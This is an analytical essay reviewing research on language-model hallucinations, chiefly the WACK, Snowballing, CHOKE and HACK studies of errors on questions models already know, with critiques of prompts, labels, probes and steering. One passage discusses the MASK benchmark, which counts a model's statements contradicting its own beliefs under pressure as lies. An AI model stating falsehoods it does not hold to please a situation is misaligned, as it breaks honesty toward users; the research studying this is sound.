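Readers of Alexander's article on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a model can know that it is guessing. Several preferred "confabulation", the psychological term for when a patient fills a gap in memory with something false and believes it, unlike a student who knows they are guessing in an exam. Alexander replied that an earlier draft had included a comparison with such patients, but that it now seemed a distraction because it was unclear how training would encourage such errors. Another reader distrusted any new name, because people can rename something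 with a bad reputation to improve its reputation.

Brain scans can show a difference between true and false memories even when people are equally sure of both. Similarly, a probe that detects wrong answers from a model's activations shows that the activations contain a sign of the error, but not that the model can use that sign to decide whether to answer.

"Guess" therefore fits some errors better than others. It suits a wrong birthday when the model has no good information and gives a different date each time, but not a popular myth that the model repeats with high confidence. A description of an invented animal is at most a guess that the animal exists. Researchers could use the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues to separate guesses from learned falsehoods by asking the same question several times and stating a higher penalty for errors each time. A model that is guessing should start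 to decline at a low confidence threshold, while one that has learned a falsehood should keep giving the same answer even at 90%. This works only if the model can judge its own confidence. AA-Omniscience uses one general instruction and HalluLens gives only the question, so neither benchmark makes this comparison.

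## WACK: provoking errors with false examples

WACK, short for "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge", is a method for collecting many errors that a model makes on questions it can answer correctly. The model has evidently stored the facts, so lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors. Researchers first check that a model can answer a question, then ask it again with a prompt designed to make it fail. In the original version, that prompt opens with other questions and false answers to them. Researchers label the resulting errors as hallucinations, but the model may only be continuing the pattern of false answers.

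### Ignorance and error

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors where the model lacks the knowledge (HK−) from errors where the model has it (HK+), because the remedies differ. A model that lacks the fact has to look it up or decline to answer, whereas changing the model's activations might be enough to get the correct answer if it already has the fact.

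The same team had tried this in April 2024. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of steering a model away from wrong answers. Steering adds no facts, so every method would look weak on a test full of questions that the model had never learned to answer. The team therefore needed cases where the model gave a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly.

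They define a closed-book hallucination as a model's answer that "deviates from the world knowledge it has in its parameters". The cause of the error doesn't matter under this definition, so a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one because the prompt calls for it has still hallucinated.

### Building the first dataset

Simhi and colleagues drew 20,000 questions at random from TriviaQA and dropped those with gold answers longer than five tokens. Meta's Llama-2-7B then answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers concluded that the model did not know the gold answer if it never appeared, and had no clear preference for it if it appeared one to three times. They kept only the questions with four or five correct answers. This test is fairly lenient, since a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would pass about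 half the time.

ChatGPT supplied 20 easy questions, each with a true answer and a false answer of the same kind. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra in the true version and Sydney in the false one. The false versions are called "bad-shots". The model answered each TriviaQA question twice, once after three true examples and once after three false ones. One of the false prompts gave Berlin as the capital of France, Pablo Picasso as the painter of the Mona Lisa and the Golgi apparatus as the powerhouse of the cell, then asked which English king is buried in Worcester Cathedral. Llama-2 answered Henry VIII, but the right answer is King John.

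The labels come from ranks. At each step a model orders all possible next tokens from most to least probable. Simhi and colleagues took the average rank of the gold answer's tokens under each prompt and computed the difference:

s = average rank after false examples − average rank after true examples

WACK labels a question "grounded" if s is 0, and "hallucination" if s is 1 or more and the model answered correctly after the true examples. It removes all other cases.

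For Llama-2-7B, this produced 4,553 grounded questions, 1,451 hallucinations and 10,306 others. The others include both questions the model could not answer and known questions that met neither condition, so the counts do not measure how often false examples changed a known answer. Of the questions labeled as either grounded or hallucinations, 24% were hallucinations.

### What a change in rank can miss

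The rule doesn't use what the model wrote after the false examples, so the label can disagree with the answer, as the invented cases below show. Rank 1 is the most probable token.

| Gold answer | Token ranks after true examples | Token ranks after false examples | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 1 | 0 | Grounded |
| One token | 1 | 2 | 1 | Hallucination |
| Three tokens | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.33 | Removed |
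| Three tokens | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 1 | Hallucination |

In the second row the gold token no longer ranks first, so greedy decoding will start with a different token. The answer is then usually wrong, but the model might only have switched from "Nile" to "the Nile", in which case a correct answer would be labeled a hallucination. In the third row the model also departs from the gold answer, but the change is too small to count. The rule therefore drops some real errors on longer answers that it would have kept on one-word answers.

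These faults seem to have had little effect overall. Simhi and colleagues also generated answers for a test set split evenly between the two labels, and without steering, 49.4% of the outputs contained the gold answer. If every label had matched the output, the figure would have been 50%. Labeling errors in opposite directions could cancel out, but the simplest explanation is that most labels matched the output.

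### A prompt that asks for wrong answers

A more serious problem is that the two prompts differed in more than their examples. In the prompt with true examples, each answer followed the word "answer:". In the prompt with false ones, it followed "wrong answer:", and so did the blank that the model had to fill. (The appendix of the April paper lists the false pairs with plain "answer:", but the sample prompts printed beside Llama-2's answers have "wrong answer:".)

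With that wording, the reply "Henry VIII" follows the prompt. It also isn't a false statement, because Henry VIII is a wrong answer to the question about Worcester Cathedral. The dataset counts "King John" as grounded, but that reply doesn't follow the prompt.

Llama-2 did not follow it very often, since about three quarters of the labeled questions were grounded. It is a base model, trained to continue text rather than carry out instructions, so a single word may have had little influence. It did pick up the format. In one sample, a steered Llama-2 continued past its answer and wrote a new question about the capital of Canada, followed by "wrong answer:".

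The team also tested Goat-7B, a version of Llama-2 with further training. Of its labeled questions, 2,618 were grounded and 1,507 (37%) were hallucinations, compared with 24% hallucinations for Llama-2. If the extra training made Goat better at following instructions, compliance would produce this kind of difference. The difference could also mean that Goat's knowledge was less secure.

The April experiment compares only true examples headed "answer:" with false ones headed "wrong answer:", so it cannot separate the effect of the false examples from the effect of the word "wrong". That would take four prompts, with true and false examples under each heading.

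Some of the false examples are also not clearly false. One gives the number of continents as six, which is correct in systems that count Europe and Asia, or the two Americas, as one. Another gives the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second, which is within 0.1% of the exact value. A third gives the number of planets as nine, the standard answer until astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. A prompt with three of the 20 pairs chosen at random has a 40% chance of including at least one of these. Including one probably makes errors rarer, because a defensible answer weakens the pattern of false answers in the other examples.

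The steering experiments support the claim that the model had stored the facts. On the half-and-half test set, the best method raised the share of correct outputs from 49.4% to 62.2%. It added a steering vector to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, only where a probe predicted a hallucination. If it made no correct answers wrong, it corrected about a quarter of the wrong ones. But the vector was computed entirely from activations that followed false examples, so adding it may improve the model's recall, or it may only stop the model from imitating those examples.

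### "Snowballing": the same examples without the word "wrong"

In the later paper, Simhi and colleagues used the same 20 false pairs but put "answer:" before every answer. They also replaced the ranks with a simpler rule. A question counts as known if the model gets it right in all six attempts after true examples. A known question becomes HK+ if the gold answer is missing from the model's greedy answer after three false examples. They still called this the bad-shot setting in the first version of the paper, but renamed it "Snowballing" in later versions.

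| Model | Known TriviaQA questions | Of these, HK+ | Known Natural Questions | Of these, HK+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15,829 | 1,675 (11%) | 7,038 | 1,104 (16%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,097 | 2,563 (16%) | 7,904 | 1,859 (24%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 15,493 | 2,841 (18%) | 7,108 | 1,546 (22%) |

Models can therefore make these errors without being explicitly asked for wrong answers. For example, when asked what colour the stars on the American flag are, Mistral answered "White" after true examples and "Red" after false ones. Gemma changed its answer to another question from Labor Day to Independence Day, and Llama changed its answer for the first chancellor of a united Germany in 1990 from Helmut Kohl to John F. Kennedy.

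The prompt is still an implicit request for an absurd answer, since it gives three absurd answers to easy questions and models are trained to continue text. On this reading, it is surprising that the models did not follow the pattern on 76% to 89% of known questions. One possible explanation is that the examples override a stored fact only when the model holds it weakly. That would fit the higher error rates on Natural Questions if models hold those facts less firmly, but the paper does not test this.

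Some answers would probably have changed with any new prompt. When the team varied the examples, temperature and answer length in the knowledge test, an average of 92% to 94% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions stayed in the same category. The paper does not report how many known questions a model would miss after three different true examples, so we can't tell how much of the 11% to 18% on TriviaQA is due to the false answers themselves. A change of prompt can't explain all of these errors, because milder prompts in the same study produced fewer.

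HK+ labels are better protected from errors in the answer key and the grading than the labels in most closed-book tests. Before a question enters the HK+ group, the model must give the gold answer six times. A wrong gold answer will rarely pass this check, because the model would have to share the mistake. Exact match will also rarely reject a correct answer, unless the false examples change the model's wording.

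The HK− group has the opposite problem, because it includes every question that the model never answers with the gold wording, even if the gold answer is bad or the model is right in different words. HK− makes up 64% to 68% of the labeled questions on Natural Questions, where Roberts and colleagues found that many answers rejected by exact match were not truly wrong. The results tables in the WACK paper head the HK− column "Do-not-know", but six failures to match a string don't show that the model doesn't know the answer.

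### Telling the model to ignore the errors

If a model gives wrong answers because the prompt seems to call for them, telling it to answer truthfully should correct some of them. Simhi and colleagues tested this by instructing models to give answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 49.2% of Mistral's HK+ errors on TriviaQA and 51.0% on Natural Questions, but only 9% to 15% of Gemma's.

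Mistral's result suggests that about half its errors depended on how it interpreted the task. In those cases the model had the fact, and one sentence asking for accuracy was enough to produce the correct answer even with the false examples still in place. We would expect this if the model had been imitating the examples. A request for accuracy would be less likely to help a model that had temporarily lost access to the fact.

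The effect was sensitive to wording, though. When the team repeated the test with a paraphrase asking for answers that are "completely factual and accurate, irrespective of any problems in the text", Mistral's recovery rate fell by about two thirds.

| Model | HK+ errors recovered, TriviaQA | HK+ errors recovered, Natural Questions | HK− errors recovered, TriviaQA | HK− errors recovered, Natural Questions |
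|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.6% | 18.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18.2% | 16.4% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The two instructions mean the same thing, so a model that followed their meaning should have responded to both in the same way. Mistral seems to have responded partly to the particular words. This makes Gemma's low recovery rate hard to interpret. Gemma's errors may have had less to do with imitation, or the instruction may have affected its output less than the three examples that contradicted it. Judging by their names, the three models are base models, which often follow examples more readily than instructions.

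The table supports the distinction between HK+ and HK−. In every row, the instruction recovered at least three times as many HK+ errors as HK− errors. But this follows largely from how the team sorted the questions. The model had already answered every HK+ question correctly six times and had not answered any HK− question correctly, so almost any change of prompt should recover more HK+ errors. The difference confirms that HK+ facts are easier to bring out, but it doesn't explain why the false examples had suppressed them.

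### How models copy false examples

More direct evidence of imitation comes from inside the model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, each preceded by up to 40 solved examples. The example labels were correct in one version and consistently wrong in another, so that all sports articles might be marked "business" and all business articles "science". Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model shown wrong labels has the information needed to give the right label but imitates the wrong one.

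GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after the consistently wrong ones. It also followed the pattern of errors in the wrong examples. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label they implied about twice as often after 40 examples as after none. Random labels and half-correct labels also lowered accuracy, but about half as much.

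A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the logit lens technique shows what the model would answer if it stopped partway. In GPT-J, correct and incorrect examples produced similar accuracy until about layer 13 or 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. When the researchers skipped everything after layer 16, accuracy after incorrect examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy after correct ones fell by only 1.5 points. They found the same pattern in 10 other models, including Llama-2-7B, the model in the first WACK dataset. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, however, the gain from skipping layers was less than one point.

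Most of the harm came from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Disabling the heads in GPT-J's late layers helped almost as much as skipping those layers entirely, while disabling their other main component barely helped. Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads that attended to the wrong labels of similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing these five, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across 14 datasets.

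This is good evidence that a model can be closer to the right answer partway through its processing than at the end, and that copying is part of the reason. It does not show that the model had the right answer in every case. Even at its best layer, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate after wrong examples than after correct ones, so the late layers cannot explain all of the lost accuracy.

The mechanism may also work differently on trivia. In the classification tasks, the wrong label is in the prompt, and an attention head can copy it. "Independence Day" does not appear in the false examples that led Gemma to give that answer, and no rule that turns Paris into Berlin and hydrogen into helium would select it. The model must have picked up something more general, such as "give a false answer of the same type". The WACK prompts also have only three examples, whereas the accuracy gap in the classification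 tasks tended to grow as the number of examples approached 40.

The steering results from April fit this account loosely. On the trivia questions, steering the attention component of Llama-2 raised correct outputs from 49.4% to 57.0%, while steering the MLP had almost no effect. A better test would be to apply the logit lens to HK+ questions and see whether "Labor Day" ranks first in the middle layers and then falls below "Independence Day" near the end.

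### Models that defend their own errors

The name "Snowballing" comes from a different experiment. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in a single step, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave a justification for that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, giving 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

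The researchers wrote 500 questions of this kind about prime numbers, 500 about American senators and their colleges, and 500 about flight connections. They then asked each model, in isolation, about each false claim it had made to justify a wrong answer. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first word rather than because they lacked the knowledge.

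The recognition rates may be too high. Almost all the claims the models had to check were false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would appear to recognise its mistakes. Mixing in an equal number of true claims would have exposed this tendency. However, committing to an answer too early does seem to cause errors. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, the models made no errors on the senator questions and far fewer on the other two sets.

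Simhi and colleagues cite this as the model for their own prompts, but the two situations differ in ways that matter for the label. GPT-4 made the first error with no false examples in the prompt, and the second error was needed to support the first. In WACK, the researchers supply the errors, which concern unrelated subjects. For example, the false claim that Berlin is the capital of France doesn't imply that the stars on the American flag are red. So consistency in WACK can only mean consistency of style, or of the character who seems to be answering.

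*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as the result of learned associations between sequences of tokens. It suggests that both false premises and repeated wrong answers strengthen the association with the wrong output. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the link to "Elton John". This explanation works well when the false material is about the same subject as the question. It explains less about WACK, where the examples are general trivia, usually with no special connection to the wrong answer.

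### Imitation or lying

Like WACK, some research on honesty compares a model's ordinary answers with its answers under some kind of pressure. The MASK benchmark (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it treats as true. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages it to say otherwise, such as having to defend a company's reputation. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answer, MASK counts it as a lie.

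By that measure, Mistral's "Red" would be close to a lie, since the model had answered "White" in a neutral setting. But lying usually requires intending to make someone believe the falsehood, and in the false-example setup the model has no one to deceive and nothing to gain. A person shown three absurd answers who adds a fourth is playing along. MASK's situations include a motive and an audience, so "lie" fits more naturally there, although it is disputed whether language models have intentions at all.

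In the April paper, Simhi and colleagues themselves lean towards imitation as an explanation. They chose false examples because earlier work had suggested that models simulate different personas and can state falsehoods in character even when they have the correct information. They call the resulting errors hallucinations because they contradict the model's knowledge. Someone who accepts this definition can agree with every observation about imitation and still call the errors hallucinations.

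The label matters most when researchers choose a remedy. If the errors are failures of recall, the remedy is to make stored facts easier to reach. If they are imitation, the model has to learn when to stop following a pattern, and better recall may not help. If they were lies, researchers would look for the incentive. Zhang and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could show Mistral its own answer in a new conversation and ask whether the stars on the flag are red. If it answers no, the failure was not one of recall. Neither WACK paper reports this check.

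### Are the false examples realistic?

Simhi and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that prompts in ordinary use contain errors too. Users get facts wrong, and models make mistakes early in a conversation that remain in the text they read before replying again. If an error in the prompt makes a model get an unrelated question wrong, the user is still misinformed.

This is a good reason to study the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is common. Users seldom write three false answers in a row to very easy questions, in the same format as the model's next reply. A more typical mistake is a single false assumption about the subject of the question. The closest natural case is probably a long quiz or a batch of questions in which the model has already given several wrong answers. Even there, the earlier mistakes would tend to be on difficult questions and look less like a deliberate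 pattern. The rates of 11% to 24% are therefore specific to this prompt and don't estimate how often these models generally give wrong answers to questions they know.

The team's other defence is that probes trained on these errors also work elsewhere. After a model was shown false examples, a probe could sort its answers into correct, HK+ and HK− with 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. All three groups included the false examples, so the probe cannot have succeeded just by detecting them. Using five false examples instead of three gave similar results. Probes trained on HK+ errors were also better at finding other HK+ errors than probes trained on wrong answers that a model had written on request.

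Simhi and colleagues then trained a probe to distinguish HK+ errors from correct answers when the prompt contained false examples. They tested it on answers given after a story about a weak student named Bob who has to take a difficult test. The probe was up to 10 points less accurate than one trained on answers given after the story, but still above chance. They take this as support for using artificial prompts to study HK+ errors in general.

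The result shows that the probe learned to detect more than copying from the examples. But the story also encourages wrong answers, because it casts the model as someone who is expected to make mistakes. A probe could therefore pass this test by detecting that the model is playing an unreliable speaker, rather than by detecting failed recall. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the probe also detects HK+ errors after ordinary questions, when nothing in the prompt suggests that a wrong answer is wanted.

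## Later WACK, CHOKE and HACK: provoking errors with milder prompts

If only prompts with false examples made models miss questions they could otherwise answer, HK+ errors might just be imitation. Simhi and colleagues therefore also tried prompts with only true examples, and some of these prompts also ask for accurate answers. The later WACK paper compares these milder prompts with false examples. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used two of the milder prompts to study errors that models make with high certainty, which they call CHOKE (Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence). HACK (October 2025) has no false-example setting.

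Models still missed some questions they knew the answers to after the milder prompts, although far fewer than after false examples. Imitation can't explain these errors, but ordinary sensitivity to prompt changes might.

### The six-answer knowledge test

All three papers use the knowledge test from the false-example experiments, in which a question counts as known if the model's six answers, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all contain the gold answer. On TriviaQA, 66.0% of the questions counted as known for Llama-3.1-8B, and it got 30.6% wrong every time. Simhi and colleagues set aside the other 3.4%, which it got right only some of the time.

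Six correct answers out of six sounds strict, but the low temperature makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a single wrong answer 30%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the chance of a right answer becomes

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845

The greedy answer is right, and the probability that all five samples are right is 0.845⁵, or about 43%. Questions classed as known can therefore include some that the model answers correctly only most of the time, and a small change to the prompt could make it answer wrongly.

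### The milder prompts

To find HK+ errors, the researchers put a new text and then one true example before each known question. They then check whether the greedy answer still contains the gold answer.

| Prompt | Text before the example |
|---|---|
| Truthful | One of ten instructions to be accurate, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." |
| Persona | One of ten requests for help with hard questions, each in the voice of a different character, such as a nature lover or an anxious grandmother |
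| Alice-Bob | A story about two students taking a hard test, in which the model answers as Bob, the weaker one |
| Child | A request for help with a big school project that is "kind of hard to understand" |
| Realistic | One of 56 prompts, from short requests for help to detailed instructions for a knowledgeable assistant |

After a Truthful prompt, Llama changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Gemma changed its name for a solid with five flat faces from the correct "pentahedron" to "pentagon", which is a flat shape.

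Fifty of the 56 prompts in the Realistic group are paraphrases of a single instruction to be clear and factual. The group also includes the Child and Alice-Bob prompts. HACK's main comparison uses ten of the 56.

Simhi and colleagues also asked four graduate students to rate how neutral five of their prompts sounded, from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The average was 2.56, between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral". The students rated jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, as more leading, with an average of 3.60.

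### How often models missed known questions

The table gives the share of known questions that each model missed. The three models have seven to nine billion weights.

| Prompt | Gemma, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, TriviaQA | Gemma, Natural Questions | Llama, Natural Questions | Mistral, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
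| Truthful | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Persona | 4.1% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

False examples had produced rates of 11% to 24%, so they clearly raise the rate. But the Truthful errors are better evidence that HK+ exists, because the prompt asks for accuracy and its only example is true. A model that answers "Arctic fox" is therefore neither obeying an instruction to be wrong nor copying wrong answers.

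The error rates also vary surprisingly little between prompts. Alice-Bob, which casts the model as a weak student, produced only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points more errors than Truthful, which tells the model to be accurate. Most of the errors seem to come from something the prompts share rather than from their specific content.

### Playing the weak student

The Alice-Bob prompt encourages wrong answers, as false examples do. It says Bob needs only two right answers out of four to pass, recommends guessing over leaving a blank, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

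CHOKE's published counts allow an estimate of how much this matters, because the Child prompt also involves a student but gives the model no role and has no spelling mistakes. Simhi and colleagues tested base models and instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. The table shows the share of known Natural Questions items that each version missed, calculated from their counts.

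| Model | Base, Child | Base, Alice-Bob | Instruction-tuned, Child | Instruction-tuned, Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.8% | 6.6% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 10.7% | 10.0% | 16.9% | 17.8% |

Playing Bob changed the base models' error rates by less than two points, and Mistral made slightly fewer errors. The error rates of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma were almost five points higher when they played Bob. We would expect this if models trained to follow instructions are also better at staying in character. Role-play therefore probably explains some Alice-Bob errors in those two models, but most of the errors need another explanation, since error rates with the Child prompt were already high.

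### One example instead of three

The knowledge test uses three examples and every milder prompt uses one, so when a model misses a known question after a Truthful prompt, the cause could be the added instruction, having fewer examples or being given a different example.

When Simhi and colleagues varied only the settings of the knowledge test, an average of 6% to 8% of TriviaQA questions changed category. That is at least as large as the effect of the mildest prompts on TriviaQA, which was 4% to 5%.

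The two figures are not strictly comparable. The 6% to 8% covers all questions and three categories (known, unknown and in between). If a model answers correctly five times out of five in one version and four times out of five in another, the question changes category, even though the greedy answer may be right both times. The HK+ rate covers only known questions and counts only wrong greedy answers.

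The average agreement comes from comparing eight versions of the test in pairs, and one version lowers it considerably. That version had no examples and agreed with the others on only about 80% of questions. It appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so if those seven averaged 80%, the other 21 must have averaged 96% to 98%. Swapping the three examples for three others, or changing the temperature, therefore seems to have changed the result for only 2% to 4% of questions, while removing the examples changed it for about 20%. The milder prompts reduce the number of examples from three to one, so their effect could fall anywhere between these figures.

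To settle this, researchers could run a control in which they ask the known questions again after one true example, with no added text, and count the wrong greedy answers. If Llama missed about 5% of TriviaQA questions in this run, the Truthful instruction would account for almost none of the 5.3 points, but if it missed 1%, the instruction would account for about four. Each question should have the same example in both runs, so that only the added text differs.

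If the control, with its one plain example, produces as many errors as a Truthful prompt, the errors show that the model recalls some facts unreliably, and we need not assume that the instruction interfered with its knowledge. They would still be errors, because a model that names the Arctic fox after one example has missed a question that it got right six times.

### Do the same errors come back?

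If HK+ errors were only noise, a second prompt should produce a mostly different set of them. HACK measures this by dividing the number of errors that two prompts have in common by the number that at least one of them produced:

overlap = errors after both prompts / errors after either prompt

For the same model, the overlap in errors between two prompts was 29% to 47%. If each prompt caused errors at random on 5% of known questions, the overlap would be under 3%, so models tend to miss the same questions with both prompts. At 47% overlap, about a third of the errors from one prompt still don't recur with the other, and at 29% more than half don't. Some of the overlap could come from the reduction from three examples to one, which is common to all the prompts.

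CHOKE applies a stricter test to the errors that models make with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measure certainty by the probability of the first answer token, how far that exceeds the probability of the next most likely token, and how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they choose the threshold that best separates correct answers from errors. In HACK, 9% to 43% of HK+ errors fell on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

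They then calculated the overlap between the certain errors from the Child prompt and those from the Alice-Bob prompt. For Llama on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, it was 27%. For comparison, they ran a permutation test, in which they drew random subsets of the same size from all the errors after each prompt and repeated this 10,000 times. The random subsets overlapped by 4% on average, so the 27% overlap is far too large to be chance. The same was true of every model and dataset they tested.

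The test shows only that certainty is stable across prompts. Suppose two prompts each produce 100 errors, 50 of which are shared. The overall overlap is then 50/150, or 33%. If we pick 20 errors at random from each set, we can expect only two shared errors to appear in both selections, an overlap of about 5%. If we instead pick the 20 most certain errors from each set, and certainty doesn't depend on the prompt, about ten shared errors will appear in both selections and the overlap will again be 33%. Picking the 20 least certain errors would also give 33%.

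Simhi and colleagues found that the least certain errors also recur more than random selections do, but less than certain errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 18% for the least certain errors, 27% for certain errors and 4% for random selections. These results are good evidence that confident errors are more than accidents of measurement, but they don't show what causes them, or that their cause differs from that of other HK+ errors.

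Confident errors matter because they get past systems that decline to answer when the model's certainty is low. The problem may be worse in instruction-tuned models. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

The label "certain" can overstate the model's confidence, however. In one of CHOKE's published examples, the first token of Gemma's answer had a probability of only 0.31. That counts as certain because it is high relative to the model's other answers.

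### Errors that are correct answers

That example also has a flawed gold answer. The question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area, and the gold answer is "biodiversity", which Gemma gave in the knowledge test. After the Child prompt, Gemma answered "species richness", which CHOKE counts as a hallucination. Ecologists use "species richness" for exactly this measure, so it is a better answer than "biodiversity".

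CHOKE gives six examples of confident errors, and a second one is also doubtful. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version first named June Lockhart and then Molly Parker. Both are correct, since Lockhart was in the 1960s series and Parker was in the 2018 remake. The other four errors look real. For instance, Llama named Miley Cyrus as the writer of a song she sang but did not write.

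Six chosen examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show a weakness in the method. A plainly wrong gold answer will rarely pass the knowledge test, but a question with two correct answers can pass easily. If the model gives the answer in the key six times and then switches to the other correct answer after a new prompt, that correct answer is labeled HK+. Such mislabeled answers may be especially common among confident errors, since a model would plausibly assign high confidence to a correct answer. The model may also give the same alternative answer under a second prompt, which would raise the overlap in the permutation test.

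These two examples had survived a strict filter. Simhi and colleagues found that exact match was often inadequate, especially for instruction-tuned models, so they removed supposed errors that contained a synonym of the gold answer, shared most of its words or differed from it by only a letter or two. This eliminated 10% to 45% of them. They call the filter very harsh, so it probably removed some real errors too.

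The later WACK paper and HACK's main comparison don't apply this filter to their HK+ rates. For the three base models and the same Alice-Bob prompt, the rates in CHOKE are about a fifth to two fifths lower. That difference may partly come from CHOKE's longer answers, since ten tokens leave more room for the gold answer than five. A substantial part of the 4% to 14% may therefore be due to wording and answer length.

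### Recovering the right answer with an instruction

The later WACK paper also tests whether the request for accuracy that it tried on false examples can undo these errors. After the three milder prompts, the request corrected 17% to 35% of HK+ errors but only 1% to 3% of HK− errors. A paraphrase of the request gave similar results for Gemma and Llama but helped Mistral less.

As with false examples, much of the difference comes from how the team sorted the questions. The Truthful results are the most informative because those prompts already included a request for accuracy, yet adding a second one corrected between 17% and 34% of the errors. If the errors came from disregard for accuracy, the first request should have helped too. It seems more likely that, for some questions, the top answers are so nearly tied that any added text can change which one the model gives.

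If this explanation is right, the extra sentence should also turn some right answers into wrong ones. The published test covers only questions that the model had missed, so it counts corrections but not new errors. Adding the same sentence to known questions that the model had answered correctly would show whether it improves accuracy or only changes which questions the model gets wrong.

### Probes that work across prompts

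HACK's probes better support the idea that HK+ errors have something in common. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish HK+ errors from correct answers after one type of prompt, then tested it on answers after another type. For Llama on TriviaQA, its accuracy was within five percentage points of that of a probe trained and tested on the same type. The probe also worked between prompts that ask for accuracy and prompts that don't, which partly answers the objection that the training and test prompts in the earlier WACK experiment both encouraged wrong answers.

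It is less clear whether the probe detects a specific failure to use a stored fact or only that two answers were close. The result would also be less impressive if the same questions appeared in the probe's training and test sets, since a model often gets the same questions wrong under different prompts.

Distinguishing between correct answers, HK+ and HK− was harder. After the milder prompts, a probe did this with about 50% accuracy, compared with 60% to 70% after false examples and 33% by chance. The HK+ errors may therefore be more mixed when no false examples push the model towards a wrong answer.

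### Does steering prove that the fact was stored?

HACK's main check on its labels is steering, which Simhi and colleagues applied at 48 attention heads. They calculated one steering vector from HK+ errors and another from HK− errors, and used each only on errors of the same type.

| Model | HK+ corrected, TriviaQA | HK− corrected, TriviaQA | HK+ corrected, Natural Questions | HK− corrected, Natural Questions |
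|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18–21% | 5–7% | 7–13% | 4–7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13–17% | 5–7% | 11–19% | 2–5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 14–19% | 6–7% | 13–23% | 4–6% |

The ranges cover the four types of prompt. Steering corrected more HK+ errors in every case, but the difference was sometimes small on Natural Questions, such as 7.3% against 4.9% for Gemma after the Alice-Bob prompt.

A steering vector is an average over hundreds of questions, so it can't contain the answer to a new one. The argument that corrected answers come from the model's weights is therefore mostly convincing, but some corrections could be luck. For example, a model steered away from "Pacific Ocean" could name the right ocean by chance, because there are only a few others.

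Success on HK+ questions adds little, since the model had already produced the answer six times. The test would be more valuable if it could confirm that the model lacks the HK− facts, but failures on HK− questions are hard to interpret because steering also failed on about 80% or more of the HK+ questions, whose answers the model could produce.

With Realistic prompts on TriviaQA, steering corrected 21.2% of Gemma's HK+ errors and 4.7% of its HK− errors. If stored facts were equally easy to recover in both groups, and no corrections were due to chance, 4.7/21.2, or 22%, of the HK− facts would be stored in the model's weights. The same rough calculation gives 56% for Llama after the Alice-Bob prompt. These figures are too far apart to give a useful estimate, but they show that the steering results are compatible with many HK− labels being wrong. Simhi and colleagues themselves point out that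 a model can store a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

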